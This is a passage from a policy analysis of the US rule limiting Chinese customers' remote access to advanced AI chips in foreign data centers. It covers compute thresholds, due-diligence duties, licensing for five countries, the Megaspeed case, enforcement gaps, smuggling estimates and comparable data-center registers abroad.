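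so 758 H100s are enough to exceed it. They would fill 95 machines with eight GPUs each, well within what AWS lets one organization reserve through Capacity Blocks. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $3.6 million for 100 days. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. About 330 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs would do it.

In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s perform

758 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

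That is about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and reaching 10²⁶ FLOP with these chips would take more than ten years. The chip threshold is therefore far below what a company needs to train one of today's largest models from scratch, but high enough that most small customers stay below it.

The limit may be so low partly because the rule is meant to cover more than training. BIS wants to stop companies from using American chips for the "training or running" of advanced models, and several hundred H100s can serve many users or do a lot of fine-tuning.

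TPP measures how fast the chips can work, not how much work they do. A Chinese company could use 750 H100s for years without triggering the requirement, while one that rented 1,000 for a week would exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme would have counted the total amount of computing instead. A limit on speed is easier to apply because an operator can tell from the order whether a customer will exceed it, without waiting for usage records or determining whether the customer is training one model or several.

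The limit covers a single data center or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network. Without this provision, a provider could give a customer 700 H100s in each of five connected buildings while staying under the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also considers it important to send BIS comments on the threshold and the method of adding up capacity. If BIS counts all customers from the listed countries together, ten Chinese startups with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit, though each would be far below it alone.

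### What suppliers have to find out

Under US export law, a company has "knowledge" of something if it is certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. The government can infer this awareness if the company deliberately avoided finding out. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by not asking who will use a data center.

BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to do "robust due diligence", which includes checking whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This amounts to a know-your-customer duty, although the January 2024 proposal to impose one on cloud companies never became final. The duty's purpose is narrow, since a supplier needs to establish only whether customers are from a listed country and how much computing power they will use.

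The imaginary Singapore startup Larkfield wants to rent 6,000 H100s, about eight times the number that triggers the rule, in a Malaysian data center. If a Chinese company owned all of Larkfield, the license requirement would apply even though Larkfield's offices are in Singapore. If a Chinese holding company owned only 30%, it would probably not count as the parent, but the supplier would still have to look into the stake and might decide the order was not worth the risk.

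The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers these harmless to national security. But ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, develops language models as well as recommender systems, and both can run on the same GPUs. An operator that relies on the exemption may have to check what a customer's chips are doing long after the customer signs the contract. It would then need to classify jobs, which is much less reliable than counting chips.

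### Five countries that now need licenses

A separate provision requires a license for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who the data center's customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that someone will pass the chips on to a forbidden buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

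Companies headquartered in the US, or with an American parent, are exempt if the required reports are filed, which is monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore keep adding B300s to its São Paulo region without a license, while a Brazilian competitor needs one for the same chips. The exemption does not cover the provision on Chinese customers, so Amazon would still need a license to serve them above the threshold.

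This difference gives American companies an advantage in five countries where demand for AI compute is growing. It also leaves more of the new capacity with operators that the US government can give orders to directly. The host countries become more dependent on foreign operators, even if the number of chips on their territory keeps rising.

The two rules limit different things.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Remote-access rule |
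|---|---|---|
| Main limit | How much compute may be in each country | Who may use compute in foreign data centers |
| Amount | 50%, 25% and 7% of a company's total, plus country quotas | 12,000,000 TPP for customers from listed countries |
| American cloud companies | Had to keep at least half of their compute at home | No limit on their share abroad |
| Most other countries | License required, with exceptions | No general license requirement for many of them |
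| Status in December 2026 | Removed without ever being enforced | In force since November 19 |

BIS also restored older license requirements for several dozen countries. When BIS introduced those requirements in 2023, they covered Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Gulf states therefore did not gain unrestricted access to chips when the Diffusion Rule ended. The U.S. government can still negotiate the size of their data centers license by license, but there is no longer a published ceiling on that size.

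### The Megaspeed case

BIS published the rule a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the data-center company Megaspeed. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. But the scandal was probably not the original reason for the rule, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as long-awaited while officials were still finishing it. The same article suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

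Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because the $12 billion is for deals with one company and the $7 billion is for sales to a country. Both come from press reports, not from a court or an official finding.

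The case is relevant to the rule because Megaspeed's nationality is in dispute. Stan calls it a Singapore company and Johnson calls it a Chinese one. Before November 2026, an exporter needed a license to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it planned to install them, but not to sell to a genuine Singapore company. Now a sale to either needs a license, so BIS can investigate a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave the factory instead of trying to trace them afterward.

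The two main provisions deal with different parts of the problem. If Megaspeed kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, the remote-access provision would apply. If someone moved the chips to China without a license, that was already illegal, and only better checks on buyers and shipments would have helped.

### Doubts about enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with directing the work and writing the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule is just as binding, but BIS staff now have to interpret text they did not write and decide on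 each license application.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was more positive. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called the rule "an important step" in keeping chips out of the wrong hands.

Export rules leave at least one large gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Chips that stay in the US are never exported, so rules on exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries do not apply to them. The 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have addressed part of this problem by requiring reports on foreign customers. The US can at least inspect a data center on its own soil, and could shut it down if a new or existing law gave it the authority.

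A customer could also divide its work among unrelated providers. Five data centers with 700 H100s each would give it 3,500, more than four times the threshold. Sites that belong to different companies would probably not count as linked. BIS would have to compare all five operators' customer records to notice this, but the rule relies mainly on each supplier's own checks.

Large sites are easy to find, but finding one does not reveal who uses it. At DayOne's Malaysian data center, for example, Chinese customers would exceed the threshold by using less than 0.3% of the capacity. Satellite images cannot show such a small share, so BIS would need the operator's records or an informant.

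Physical smuggling may also undermine the rule. Nanos and colleagues, whose company SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is almost nine times the power available to the three working AI buildings at Huawei's Horinger site.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports shipping to China. The figures differ because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it was first shipped to. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, only China counts it as trade between China and Taiwan. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. The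 researchers estimate the value of this trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

The statistics are strong evidence that expensive servers pass through Southeast Asia on their way to China, but weaker evidence of how much smuggling occurs, because the trade category includes ordinary servers and price alone doesn't show whether a shipment was licensed. Nanos and colleagues also believe that the United States is the largest source of chips that others ship on to China. If they are right, licenses for five other countries will not stop most of this trade.

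The US depends partly on local governments to deal with violations abroad, and it has threatened those that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the export-control system. Malaysia had already introduced a permit requirement in July 2025 for anyone who exports American AI chips from the country or ships them through it. The permit covers movements of chips, so it would not reveal that a customer in Beijing was remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

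### What happened after the rule took effect

Some sellers of Nvidia chips went further than the rule required. Within a week, they told smaller cloud companies that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report that relied on two unnamed people and is summarized in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's own earlier limit was looser, barring sales to companies that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

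The legal allowance of up to 757 H100s may therefore be of little use in practice. A seller earns no more from a data center with a few Chinese customers than from one with none, but it has to check those customers and may get into trouble if they use more computing power than they said they would. Egan and Heim had hoped that renting would let Chinese companies have a modest amount of computing power under American supervision. If sellers refuse all such business, those companies will have more reason to buy Huawei's chips or smuggled ones.

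Thousands of B300s quickly went up for resale, many of them originally meant for data centers with Chinese customers. Asian data center operators began looking for American customers instead, and the rental price of a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Some of this may be a pause while companies apply for licenses.

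These reports are good evidence that chip suppliers are an effective point of control. A few sellers changed the plans of many data centers within days, before BIS had punished anyone under the new rule. The reports do not show how much computing power Chinese developers lost, since existing services could continue until February 2027 and nobody has published a count of the chips involved. China has threatened countermeasures. Jensen Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive by December 4, but Nanos and colleagues do not expect his return to restore the company's earlier business with China.

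### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer legal basis by adding remote access to the activities it may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then require a license for a rental itself, without treating it as a new use of the chip. It could also regulate access from abroad to chips that never left the US, including those in Chinese-owned data centers in the US.

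The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. In December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among legislation "on the way". If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, and required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or user. These requirements would help against smuggling but not against remote access, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where its exporter said it would be.

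### Registers of data centers in other countries

Some countries have begun with the simpler step of making data centers register. Norway's Electronic Communications Act, in force since January 2025, requires operators to register with the national communications authority. When the government proposed the requirement in 2024, it wanted to know who owned and ran the country's data centers and what services they provided. Ministers also hoped to turn away unwelcome projects, such as cryptocurrency mining.

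The EU collects more technical information, though for environmental reasons. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report each year to a European database on their location, installed power, and energy and water use. The public can see only combined figures. In the United Kingdom, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would have placed security duties on most data centers of 1 megawatt or more, with a higher threshold of 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner.

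The EU's limit is low enough to include almost any site that matters for AI oversight. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts for computing equipment. At that ratio, the US threshold of 758 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 650 kilowatts, and less efficient hardware would use more. A European data center above the US threshold should therefore already be in the database, unless its chips are considerably more efficient than those at Colossus 2.

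A register of this kind doesn't list the number of accelerators or the customers' names, so regulators can't tell from it whether a 20-megawatt site trains AI models or stores bank records. Governments could fairly easily add a question about the type and number of chips, which operators know and inspectors could check during a visit. Customers' identities are far more sensitive, and a yearly form would miss most short rentals. The US rule does require companies to ask who will use the chips, but it doesn't create a general register of the data centers that house them.
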